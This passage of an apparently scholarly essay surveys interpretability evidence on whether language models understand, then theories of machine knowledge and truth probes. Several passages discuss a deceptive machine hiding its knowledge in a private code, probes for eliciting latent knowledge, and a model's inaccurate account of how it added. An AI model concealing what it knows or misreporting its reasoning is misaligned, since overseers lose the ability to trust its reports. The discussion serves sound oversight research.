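One of Freeborn's experiments shows that a network can predict well without finding the most compact description. He trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, the data that Kepler used. The first predicted the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. It matched the recorded positions and reproduced Mars's apparent loops, but it contained no model of an orbit. The second had to predict using an ellipse with a few adjustable numbers. It arrived at a period of 687.05 days, against a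 true value of about 687, and an eccentricity (a measure of how stretched the ellipse is) of 0.096, against about 0.093. However, Freeborn had supplied the ellipse, which was Kepler's main discovery.

He thinks the first system is more typical. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find many local rules before one general one, and once the errors are low, training does little to reorganise the network. His *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* is that deep learning systems often have real understanding, but as a patchwork. One exception is *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its examples later switches to a general rule. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats the replacement of memorised facts by a compact mechanism as the highest of three forms of understanding.

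In their later paper, Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests something has broken. They argue that a model with several mechanisms for the same task may be more robust and more accurate. If they are right, the shortest description is not always the best, because a backup mechanism lengthens the description and adds nothing to what the system can generate until another mechanism fails.

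### Whether predicting text produces understanding

A language model's training is a form of compression in an exact sense. If a model assigns probability p to the next token, a suitable code can record that token in about log₂(1/p) bits. A token with probability ½ takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training reduces the total number of bits needed for a text, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better.

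The sender doesn't have to transmit the model's billions of weights, which would take up a great deal of space. Sender and receiver can start with identical untrained models, use the current model to encode each piece of text, and then both train on that piece. The receiver ends up with the text and the trained model. The length of the whole message is the sum of the bits used to encode each piece. Finzi and colleagues subtract the length the message would have if all the text were encoded at the rate reached by the end of training, and use the remainder as a rough estimate of how much structure the model has absorbed.

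Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument that predicting text well requires understanding it. His example is a murder mystery that is about to name the criminal. He argues that a model that can predict the name must have worked out from the evidence who did it. Finzi and colleagues add that the author never had to work this out, and could choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards. Predicting a text can therefore require abilities that were not needed to write it.

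One demonstration used sequences of eight symbols, generated from a table of how likely each symbol is to follow each of the others. The program that generated the sequences used the full table. A model was given only part of the table and learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far. This counts against the claim that a system trained to imitate a process can never learn anything beyond that process.

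A model trained on detective novels may not learn to solve murders, because solving them improves compression very little. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens that take 3 bits each to encode, and there are eight equally likely suspects. Solving the case saves at most 3 bits out of 300,000. A model could save some of those 3 bits without following the clues, by learning that the murderer is rarely the first person the police arrest. It could save far more by getting better at predicting punctuation and common phrases. Perfect prediction would require solving every case that can be solved from the clues, but real models are far from perfect, and the total number of bits doesn't show which regularities a model has found.

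Next-word prediction therefore rewards whichever method shortens the text most easily, whether that is understanding or a shortcut. It also rewards predicting people's mistakes, so even a very compact model of text might be a poor model of the things the text describes, such as fires. To test whether a model has solved a particular mystery, we could change one clue, such as by giving the butler an alibi, and see whether the model names somebody else.

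## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can test a model from the outside by changing its input, such as a clue in a murder mystery. They can also record the network's internal activations, alter some of them partway through a calculation, and see what happens to the output. Beckmann and Queloz sort the results of such experiments into three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal structure.

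| Tier | What the network has formed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A *feature*, an internal state that links the many ways in which one thing can appear | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Connections between features that represent facts, and a way to keep track when the facts change | Michael Jordan plays basketball |
| Principled | A *circuit*, a set of components that carries out a general procedure in place of many memorised facts | Addition |

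The tiers classify mechanisms, not whole models. One model can add by a general procedure and answer the next question from memory.

### Concepts

Single neurons rarely correspond to single concepts, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A network represents far more concepts than it has neurons through *superposition*, in which each concept has a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap a little. This is possible because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

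To separate the directions, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each vector of activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ is how strongly that direction is active. The number of directions n is large, but training penalises activity, so only a few of the fᵢ are above zero for any one text. Researchers label a direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

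In 2024 a team at Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, and tested the one they labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" in three ways. The feature was *sensitive*, becoming active for descriptions of the bridge in many languages and for photographs of it. It was also *specific*. Other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks activated it only weakly, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. Finally, the team *steered* the model by fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model usually explains that it has none, but with the feature turned up it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

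Steering matters because a state can track mentions of the bridge without affecting what the model writes. But setting the feature to ten times its maximum is far outside normal operation, so the result shows that the feature can influence the output but is weaker evidence of how much it usually does. Switching a feature off in a text that normally activates it is a better test of its usual influence. Queloz and Beckmann also point out that "the" feature for something is often a family of related features that do roughly the same job.

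### Facts, and a diagnosis

To complete "Michael Jordan plays", a model has to connect a feature for Michael Jordan to a feature for basketball, and its knowledge of the fact consists in that connection. Components called attention heads carry information forward from earlier words, and neurons in later layers use it to activate the basketball feature.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic used a medical case to trace such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its top answer was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention.

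The model could have produced its question directly from the symptoms described, if those words tend to follow such descriptions, or by first inferring the disease. The team replaced part of the network with a stand-in built from sparse, readable features, calculated how much each feature contributed to activating later ones, and kept only the few links that mattered out of millions. The main path ran from the symptoms to features for pre-eclampsia, and then to its other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder, were also active. When the team suppressed the pre-eclampsia feature, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

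This is good evidence that the disease feature controlled that answer. But it covers only one prompt, and the stand-in only approximates the network, with whatever it misses lumped together as error. The case is also close to a textbook one, whereas the doctor deciding whether to trust a model had an unusual patient. On this evidence, the model could link the disease to its symptoms without representing how the disease produces them, like the child who knows that faulty wiring caused the fire but not how.

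### A board that nobody showed the model

In 2023 Kenneth Li and others trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. The transcripts listed only moves, without showing the board or stating the rules. They then trained a probe, a small model that reads information out of activations, and found that it could recover whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc at each point in the game. When they edited the activations to change a disc, the model's predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the edited board. Neel Nanda and others later found that a simpler, linear probe is enough if discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move or the opponent, instead of by colour.

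Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a model tracks the state of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. The paper proposes a stricter *compression* test, which requires a model to allow the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same position.

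One of Li's Othello models, trained on random legal games, did well on the stricter tests and kept making legal moves when the researchers forced odd moves on it. Another, trained on championship games, did badly on those tests and failed as soon as play left its usual course. Expert games are probably worse training data here because they include so few of the possible positions.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, later tested whether Othello models use the board when they learn something new. They gave each model small made-up tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position, and examined how it generalised. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained network scored 0.71 and 0.84. Models tended to treat different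 boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained models to reconstruct the board, the result often had errors but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

These results are compatible with Li's. A probe shows that the position is present in the activations, and an edit shows that it affects the next move. Neither shows that the model will use the position for a different purpose, as most people expect of someone who understands a game.

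### The taxi model's map

Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, and the result at first looked clearly negative. The map they reconstructed from its routes included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could only be flyovers above other streets. To test whether a model with a good map could have produced these streets through occasional mistakes, they randomly altered turns in correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was far closer to the real one. A model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its trips without detours, but only 66% when the researchers forced it to take the worst legal turn at 1% of steps, and 6% when they did so at 10% of steps.

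Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the model behind the published map. The model had been trained on random walks. They found a direction in its activations for nearly every intersection, and could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

To test whether the model used these directions, they chose cases where the taxi was one move from its destination, subtracted the direction for its true position and added the one for a neighbouring intersection from which the last move would be different. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the move that was correct from the false position. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of trials when they used random intersections. The model also represented the streets, though less cleanly. When they activated an intersection and supplied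 a move, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77% of streets and was among the top five for 93%.

The impossible streets appear because the model sometimes loses track of its position. It stores about 4,500 intersections in superposition, in a small part of its activation space. In the test, the destination was typically 32 moves from the start, compared with nine in training. When the model has made many moves and is still far from its destination, the signal for its current position is much weaker and noise has built up. The wrong intersection then sometimes becomes the most active, and the model makes a turn that would be legal at that intersection. These errors differ from random ones, which may be why the control with altered turns gave a better map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal move rose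 from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Vafa's conclusion that the model had no real conception of Manhattan therefore looks wrong for this model, which has a fairly good map but loses track of its position on it. The conclusion still looks right for the two models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. In those, only 13% and 17% of intersections passed the same reading test, and the team recovered few of the streets. The shortest-route model was excellent at finding shortest routes, so its ordinary performance did not reveal these failures.

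### Kepler or Newton

Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton explained the shape by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems and tested which of the two it resembled. It predicted positions almost perfectly. They then gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger version of the experiment, they searched for the formula that best described its answers and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

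That comparison is partly unfair to the transformer. A planet's path around a much heavier sun barely depends on the planet's mass, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is proportionally harder to move. The transformer was given only paths, so it had little chance of getting the size of the force right for an unfamiliar planet. This excuse applies less to the test on our own solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed and the forces supplied should have been enough to set the scale.

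Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits, supplied positions as plain numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network was given.

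| Positions visible | How well a linear probe recovers the force (R², where 1 is perfect) | How well it recovers the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With a long view the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With a short one it computed forces, and the reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

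A network that sees only two positions sees too little of the orbit to extend it, so to predict well it must compute something close to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. By limiting the network to two positions, the researchers had in effect built in part of Newton's insight. They also used only probes, without editing anything inside the network, and had to know beforehand to look for force.

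The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. Dr Benchmark would presumably prefer it, while Dr Decode would prefer the other network. Woodward's questions might also distinguish the two networks. If a passing star knocked the planet off course, a rule that needs only the last two positions should make accurate predictions again at once, while an ellipse fitted to the whole history would be wrong for some time. Liu and colleagues expect a difference of this kind but did not test for it.

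### How a network came to add on circles

The clearest example of a general principle inside a network comes from *modular addition*, in which numbers return to zero at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Researchers at OpenAI trained a small network on part of a table of such sums. It soon got all of those sums right but did poorly on the rest. One researcher left it running over a holiday and returned to find that it could do the others too. This was how they discovered grokking, in which a network starts to get unseen examples right long after it has learned the ones it was trained on.

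In 2023 Nanda and others worked out what had changed in a network of this kind that added numbers up to a limit of 113. The procedure it had learned runs as follows:

1. Turn each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and record the angle's sine and cosine. The whole number k sets how many times the circle goes round as a runs from 0 to 113.
2. Combine the sines and cosines of the two inputs to get those of the combined angle, using the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for sines. Going past 113 takes care of itself, because a full turn returns to the start.
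3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct.
4. Do this for several values of k at once, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

The last step is needed because a single circle gives neighbouring answers nearly equal scores. One example uses two circles, a slow one with k = 1 and a fast one with k = 35.

| Candidate answer | Score on the slow circle | Score on the fast circle | Total |
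|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| Off by 1 | 0.998 | −0.367 | 0.632 |
| Off by 3 | 0.986 | 0.903 | 1.889 |
| Off by 42 | −0.692 | 0.998 | 0.306 |

With either circle alone, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores less than 0.002 below the correct answer. With both circles, the difference is 0.11, about 70 times as large, and adding more circles increases it further.

The switch was also less sudden than it looked. The network first memorised its examples. The circles then formed gradually, because training penalised large weights and the circular method needs smaller ones than memorisation does. During this stage the network's answers to new sums stayed poor, so testing it on them would not have revealed the change. The score on new sums jumped only at the end, when the memorised answers faded.

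This network did nothing else, so its method might not have been typical. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, looked for something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, by asking it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places round the twelve-position circle on which it represents months. It handles weekdays, hours and plain sums in the same part of the model, using circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than calendars.

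The main evidence comes from copying activations from one question into another. When the team copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the internal result of the question about August into a sum, it tended to answer 14. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Switching these off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off every other neuron of that kind in the layer instead cut it only to 86%.

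The generality is real but limited. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model, so they can't say what happens with "four months before July". They also did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. That step seems to be the weak one, since most of the model's errors within a single cycle came on questions that ran past the end of it. The model adds reliably but uses the sum less reliably: it answered some questions about months wrongly even though the transplants revealed the right sum.

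### Many mechanisms, one answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses only the final digits to determine that it ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one, as taught in schools, which is correct but isn't the method it used.

Queloz and Beckmann use the term *polyphony* for the condition in which many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to one output. Because crude mechanisms can make up a sound whole, they think it is a mistake to conclude that a model lacks understanding just because it relies on them. A teacher might reason this way about a pupil, concluding that she didn't understand addition because she relied on a rough guess and a trick with last digits.

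A network can also contain several complete mechanisms for one task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for circuits that could complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289, but they shared only 96, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Each circuit completed every test sentence correctly with the rest of the network silenced. The team later found twenty such circuits, and one with just three connections, none of which was indispensable.

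With about 32,500 connections to choose from, a search may find a combination that works in isolation but contributes little when the whole network is running, so the evidence doesn't show that GPT-2 does the task in twenty separate ways. When the researchers removed the first circuit and left everything else on, accuracy dropped to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, although more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. So the second circuit isn't simply a backup for the first. Still, the discovery of multiple working circuits undermines any claim to have found the only circuit for a task. It also undermines the inference that a model which isn't using a known good circuit must be relying on a bad one.

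Mechanisms can also interfere with one another. Queloz and Beckmann describe work on a model with a circuit that correctly judged whether an argument was logically valid. Other mechanisms, which responded to whether the premises were believable, often overrode that circuit when a valid argument had absurd premises. In another study, a model that seemed to classify film reviews well relied partly on the actors' names, and replacing an actor with one who had a different record often reversed the classification.

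### A definition in terms of sound circuitry

The definition that Queloz and Beckmann proposed in September 2026 is meant to allow for all this. A set of features, connections and circuits is *sound* for a task if its states correspond, approximately and not by accident, to the parts of the domain that matter for the task, and if it exploits that correspondence in a way that would give correct results when left in charge. A model then understands what it is doing in a given case if

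- it contains sound circuitry for the task;
- the case activates that circuitry;
- the circuitry is applied to the case correctly;
- the circuitry controls the output.

Understanding a domain means reliably meeting these conditions over a stated range of cases, though different cases may use different circuitry. The *depth* of the understanding depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is. Its *hold* depends on how reliably the circuitry activates and prevails over competing circuitry. Two models with equally patchy results may therefore need different remedies, since one may have inaccurate or narrow circuitry while the other has good circuitry that it doesn't use reliably.

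| Case | Sound circuitry? | Applied correctly? | In control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pregnant patient | Yes, for this prompt | Yes | Yes, since suppressing the disease feature changed the answer |
| Taxi model with a distant destination | Yes | Not always | Usually |
| Months that Llama gets wrong | Yes, for the sum | Often | No, the error comes in later |
| Valid arguments with absurd premises | Yes | Yes | Often not |
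| Film reviews sorted by actor | None shown | – | The actors' names often decide |

This definition draws finer distinctions than "understands" or "doesn't", and it excludes Block's machine, whose list has no parts that correspond to anything in the world. It handles a pocket calculator less well, because it implies that the calculator understands addition more deeply than Claude does. The calculator's circuits mirror addition exactly, are used whenever someone presses the plus key, and always control the display.

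Queloz and Beckmann could accept this result. That would be a better reply than saying they wrote the definition for language models, since none of the four conditions mentions language. They require anyone who attributes understanding to name the task, and a calculator that understands addition for doing sums may not understand it for explaining why we carry. This fits the definition's aim of guiding trust, since we trust calculators with sums. Hills would still say that the calculator lacks most of what understanding involves.

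### Whether it can be applied to the largest models

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that are small or several years old, and nobody can reverse-engineer a leading model in full. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this isn't necessary. Small models show which mechanisms transformers can form, and larger models may be better at forming them, for instance because they have room for circuits that serve rare tasks. A user needs evidence about only one type of task, and that evidence can be stronger or weaker. Developers increasingly publish some internal evidence when they release a model. Where there is none, Queloz and Beckmann suggest testing how a model copes with new cases and with changes of wording that shouldn't matter. They accept that such behavioural tests alone can hardly distinguish shallow understanding from deep understanding that only weakly controls what the model does.

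Internal evidence is also slow to collect. The graph for the pregnant patient explains the choice of one next phrase, while current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham wanted 10,000 questions to rule out rare ridiculous answers. Showing that sound circuitry reliably prevails also requires ruling out rare failures, so it could take as many internal analyses, each far more laborious than marking an answer. Software may eventually do most of that work.

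Polyphony makes it easier to confirm that a model meets the definition than to rule it out. If researchers find a sound circuit and show that it controls an answer, they have good evidence of understanding in that case. If they find none, the model may still have one that they missed, as GPT-2 did many times over. A regulator who wanted to show that a model does not understand a drug's side effects would have to rely mostly on the model's mistakes, which can be misleading, as the taxi model shows.

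The hardest problem, which even perfect instruments would not solve, is checking the structure found inside a model when nobody knows the correct one. In each of the successful experiments, the researchers already had a street map, the rules of Othello, Newton's law or a medical textbook to compare with what they found. A doctor who consults a model about a baffling illness has no such reference. If she learned that the answer depended on a feature for a particular disease, and that suppressing the feature changed the advice, she would know that the model hadn't merely reacted to her wording, but not whether her patient has the disease.

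## What it takes for a system to hold a fact

Suppose the doctor finds that a feature for lupus is active while a model analyzes her patient's case. The model may have concluded that the patient has lupus or ruled it out, and she needs to know which it takes to be a fact. This question is much narrower than whether the model understands medicine, but it has no settled answer either. Philosophers usually treat knowledge as a kind of true belief, which helps only if we can already tell what a machine believes.

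In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), independent researcher Alex Flint tried to explain knowledge without assuming a believer. Flint asks what physical facts would make it true that knowledge is accumulating in a particular region of a closed physical system.

Flint describes a practical worry in the comments on *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021). A robot vacuum cleaner might have learned a great deal about human psychology, and its owner would want to know this even if the vacuum never acted on it. Asking the vacuum wouldn't help, because a deceptive machine could hide what it knew. The definition therefore has to apply to the machine's internal state.

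### Four definitions and their counterexamples

**Resemblance.** A region of a system can accumulate knowledge without coming to look more like the rest of the system. A paper chart drawn on a sailing ship gradually comes to look like the nearby coast, but a computer can store the same chart as a string of zeros and ones, which looks nothing like a coast.

**Mutual information.** This definition ignores appearances and asks how much one thing allows us to work out about another. The mutual information between X and Y is

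I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H is entropy, measured in bits, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. If X and Y are unrelated, the entropy of the pair is the sum of the separate entropies and I is 0. The entropies depend on probabilities, so we have to imagine running the system many times with things in different places.

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a shipping container, which gives its position an entropy of 1 bit. Compare four records of where it is:

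- a plain note with the word "left" or "right";
- a coded note with two binary digits, which are the same if the parcel is on the left and different if it is on the right, with a coin toss deciding the first digit;
- a photograph of three pixels (left end, middle, right end) in which the parcel's pixel is the odd one out, and is equally likely to be dark on light or light on dark;
- the coded note with its first digit torn off.

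| Record | Entropy of the record | Entropy of parcel and record together | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain note | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coded note | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Photograph | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Torn coded note | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The coded note and the unprocessed photograph score as high as the plain note. Encryption lowers the score only when the key is gone, as in the last row.

Flint's counterexample is a computer that finds an object with a camera. Light from the object also strikes the computer's case and disturbs electrons there, so the case ends up with a lot of information about the object's location. By this definition, even a rock accumulates knowledge of any object whose light reaches it. One commenter, duck_master, accepted this and argued that the rock knows about human affairs if we consider it as a quantum object, but not as an ordinary lump.

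**Digital abstraction layers.** A memory cell in a computer holds a 1 or a 0, however its electrons are arranged. If we know all the ones and zeros, we can predict the next ones and zeros without knowing anything about the electrons. Flint calls a grouping of physical states with this property a digital abstraction layer. Flint suggests that only the information in such a layer counts as knowledge, which excludes the stray marks on the computer's case.

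Defining knowledge as mutual information doesn't exclude a camera that records everything and analyses nothing. No calculation can increase the mutual information between a record and the world, so a machine that replaced its footage with a model of human psychology would never gain knowledge and would usually lose some. Flint also hoped to explain how a computer could learn about its own circuits, which is a problem for this definition because everything has perfect mutual information with itself from the start. A reader of *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* pointed out, and Flint conceded, that the electrons fix the ones and zeros, so the mutual information between them is just the entropy of the ones and zeros.

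**Effects on action.** A go-kart that has seen a right-hand bend coming will do badly if someone swaps in a left-hand bend at the last moment. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall will do no worse than usual. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* turns this into a measure:

knowledge = average of (performance on a track from the start − performance after a sudden swap to that track)

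The average covers many tracks similar to the original. Attaching a video recorder to the clumsy go-kart correctly leaves its score at zero. But if the sailing ship sinks before anyone uses its chart, nobody's actions depend on the chart, so the measure implies that the crew accumulated no knowledge by drawing it. A vacuum that had learned psychology but was waiting to use it would get the same score.

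### Knowledge for a particular reader

Several commenters thought that Flint's definitions left out the reader. One said that we call the ship's chart knowledge because we expect that somebody could read it. Another proposed that a region R contains knowledge about X for an agent A to the extent that A can make its behaviour depend on X by observing R, without observing X directly. A helmsman can steer by a chart at once, but ten thousand hours of footage would be much less useful to him because he would first have to work out the coastline. The proposal had difficulty accounting for agents who could read the chart but have no reason to go near that coast.

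Chloe Thompson suggested measuring K(x) − K(x | r), the amount by which a record r shortens the shortest program that prints a fact x. She soon withdrew the idea. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program takes to run, so a coded record can score as well as a plain one. On average, the measure is also close to mutual information anyway.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues had already published a definition that deals with this problem, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). It begins with a set V of permitted readers. Each reader f takes a record x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains is what the best permitted reader can't remove:

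H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

The *usable information*, or V-information, is the improvement over having no record at all:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no record) − H_V(Y | X)

V has to include readers who ignore the record, so that a confusing record never scores below zero.

Suppose V contains only *linear* readers, who must base their probabilities on a weighted sum of the digits or pixels. The plain note still gives them 1 bit about the parcel. The coded note gives them 0, because no weighted sum separates 00 and 11 from 01 and 10. The photograph also gives them 0, because swapping light and dark reverses the effect of every weight without moving the parcel. If somebody decodes the note and writes down "left", the usable information rises from 0 to 1, while the mutual information stays at 1.

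This handles most of Flint's cases. Turning footage into a model can now count as a gain, and no feasible reader could use the marks on the computer's case. The sunken chart also counts, because V describes what readers could do with a record, whether or not anyone reads it.

The drawback is that the score depends on the choice of V. If V includes a reader who can compare two digits, the coded note scores a full bit. If V includes every possible reader, usable information becomes mutual information again, and the problem with the rock returns. For the vacuum, V should cover what its own machinery can decode, which requires the owner to know what that machinery can do. If V covered only what the owner can decode, a vacuum that stored its psychology in a private code would score close to zero, and that is the case Flint fears most.

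Flint resisted making knowledge depend entirely on an interpreter, and asked whether there is no objective difference between an ordinary rock and an alien artefact that any intelligent species could decode. Usable information gives a partial answer, because a far wider range of readers can get information from the artefact than from the rock. This is a fact about the artefact, even if no particular range of readers is the correct one.

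Permanent facts raise a separate difficulty. Paris is in France every time we run the system, so its location has zero entropy and no record can carry information about it. Researchers who study language models avoid this problem by varying the statement. They show a model many true and false sentences and test whether a limited reader, usually a linear probe, can use the activations to identify the true ones.

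### Four standards for a belief

A successful probe shows that a model contains information the probe can use, but not that the model believes anything. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. Anyone who reverses his tips gets excellent forecasts, so the tips contain usable information. But the uncle invests his own money according to the original tips, so the reversed forecasts aren't his beliefs.

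The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, later proposed four standards that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). They treat all four as matters of degree.

| Standard | What it requires | What might also meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What we read from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer | A state for "true and easy to check online" |
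| Coherence | The readings fit together across negations, rewordings and combinations such as "A and B" | A state for "most Westerners believe this" |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works for cities, numbers and people alike | The same state, if it covers every subject |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to write | A state for "the user would like to hear this", unless we check how the model uses it |

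The uncle's reversed tips fail the standard of use. To test whether a model uses a fact, researchers can change the model's internal state and watch its output. For example, if a model recommends an umbrella in the rain, but recommends a newspaper instead after someone edits its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, it was probably relying on that belief. The test is harder to apply in general because what a model does with a belief depends on what it is trying to achieve, and true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest adviser.

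Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, although they most want to know what a model thinks about unsettled ones. Uniformity is a criterion partly for our convenience. A model that tracked the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another would still have beliefs of a sort, but we couldn't find a new belief without knowing where to look.

Herrmann and Levinstein had a further reason to look inside models, since models in 2024 did little except produce text. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks with tools, because their choices provide more evidence of what they believe. Flint's reason still applies, since a deceptive agent can choose its actions as carefully as its words.

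### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false may learn what people think. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), tried to avoid this by using no labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

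1. Write pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".
2. Run each one through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Adjust the activations to remove the average difference between the two kinds of sentence, so that the word "not" doesn't give the game away.
4. Train a probe to make the following quantity as small as possible, where p⁺ and p⁻ are its outputs for the two statements:

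(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the outputs add up to 1. The second penalises outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, whichever statement is true. The probe was often more than 80% accurate, and was usually slightly more accurate than the model's own answers. This suggested that a model might hold a fact that it doesn't report, which is important for the alignment problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

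Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b, using plain sentences and their negations. The probes had very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the worst possible score. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a "not" and 0.04 for sentences with one. Despite step 3, the probe had learned to detect the negation, which satisfied the formula almost perfectly.

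Labels didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on labelled statements about other subjects classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly, but only 37% to 41% of their negations. Scores that far below 50% show that the probes had found something systematic that the word "not" reversed. Adding the original facts and some other negated sentences to the training data raised accuracy on the negations only to between 53% and 60%.

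Levinstein and Herrmann also give a reason why better adjustments might not rescue the unsupervised method. For any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" satisfies the coherence condition just as well as "true". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly notes that once the grammatical difference is gone, the most prominent difference left in the activations needn't be knowledge. And *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that even random linear probes can be surprisingly accurate. Burns's probes did better than lucky random ones would, but many different directions score well, so a high score doesn't identify the model's own representation of truth.

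### What newer probes have found

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) suggests why a model trained only to predict text might learn to represent truth. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, a model that can tell whether a text has been accurate so far will predict the rest of it better. A small network trained on text of this kind first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones.

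*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) challenges the conclusion drawn from negation and proposes that success depends more on the model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows that the layer matters too. It measures probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4. On negated sentences, its AUROC was about 0 between layers 4 and 10, but it did well from the middle layers onwards. The early layers seem to register mainly whether Paris and France go together, while later layers seem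 to take account of "not".

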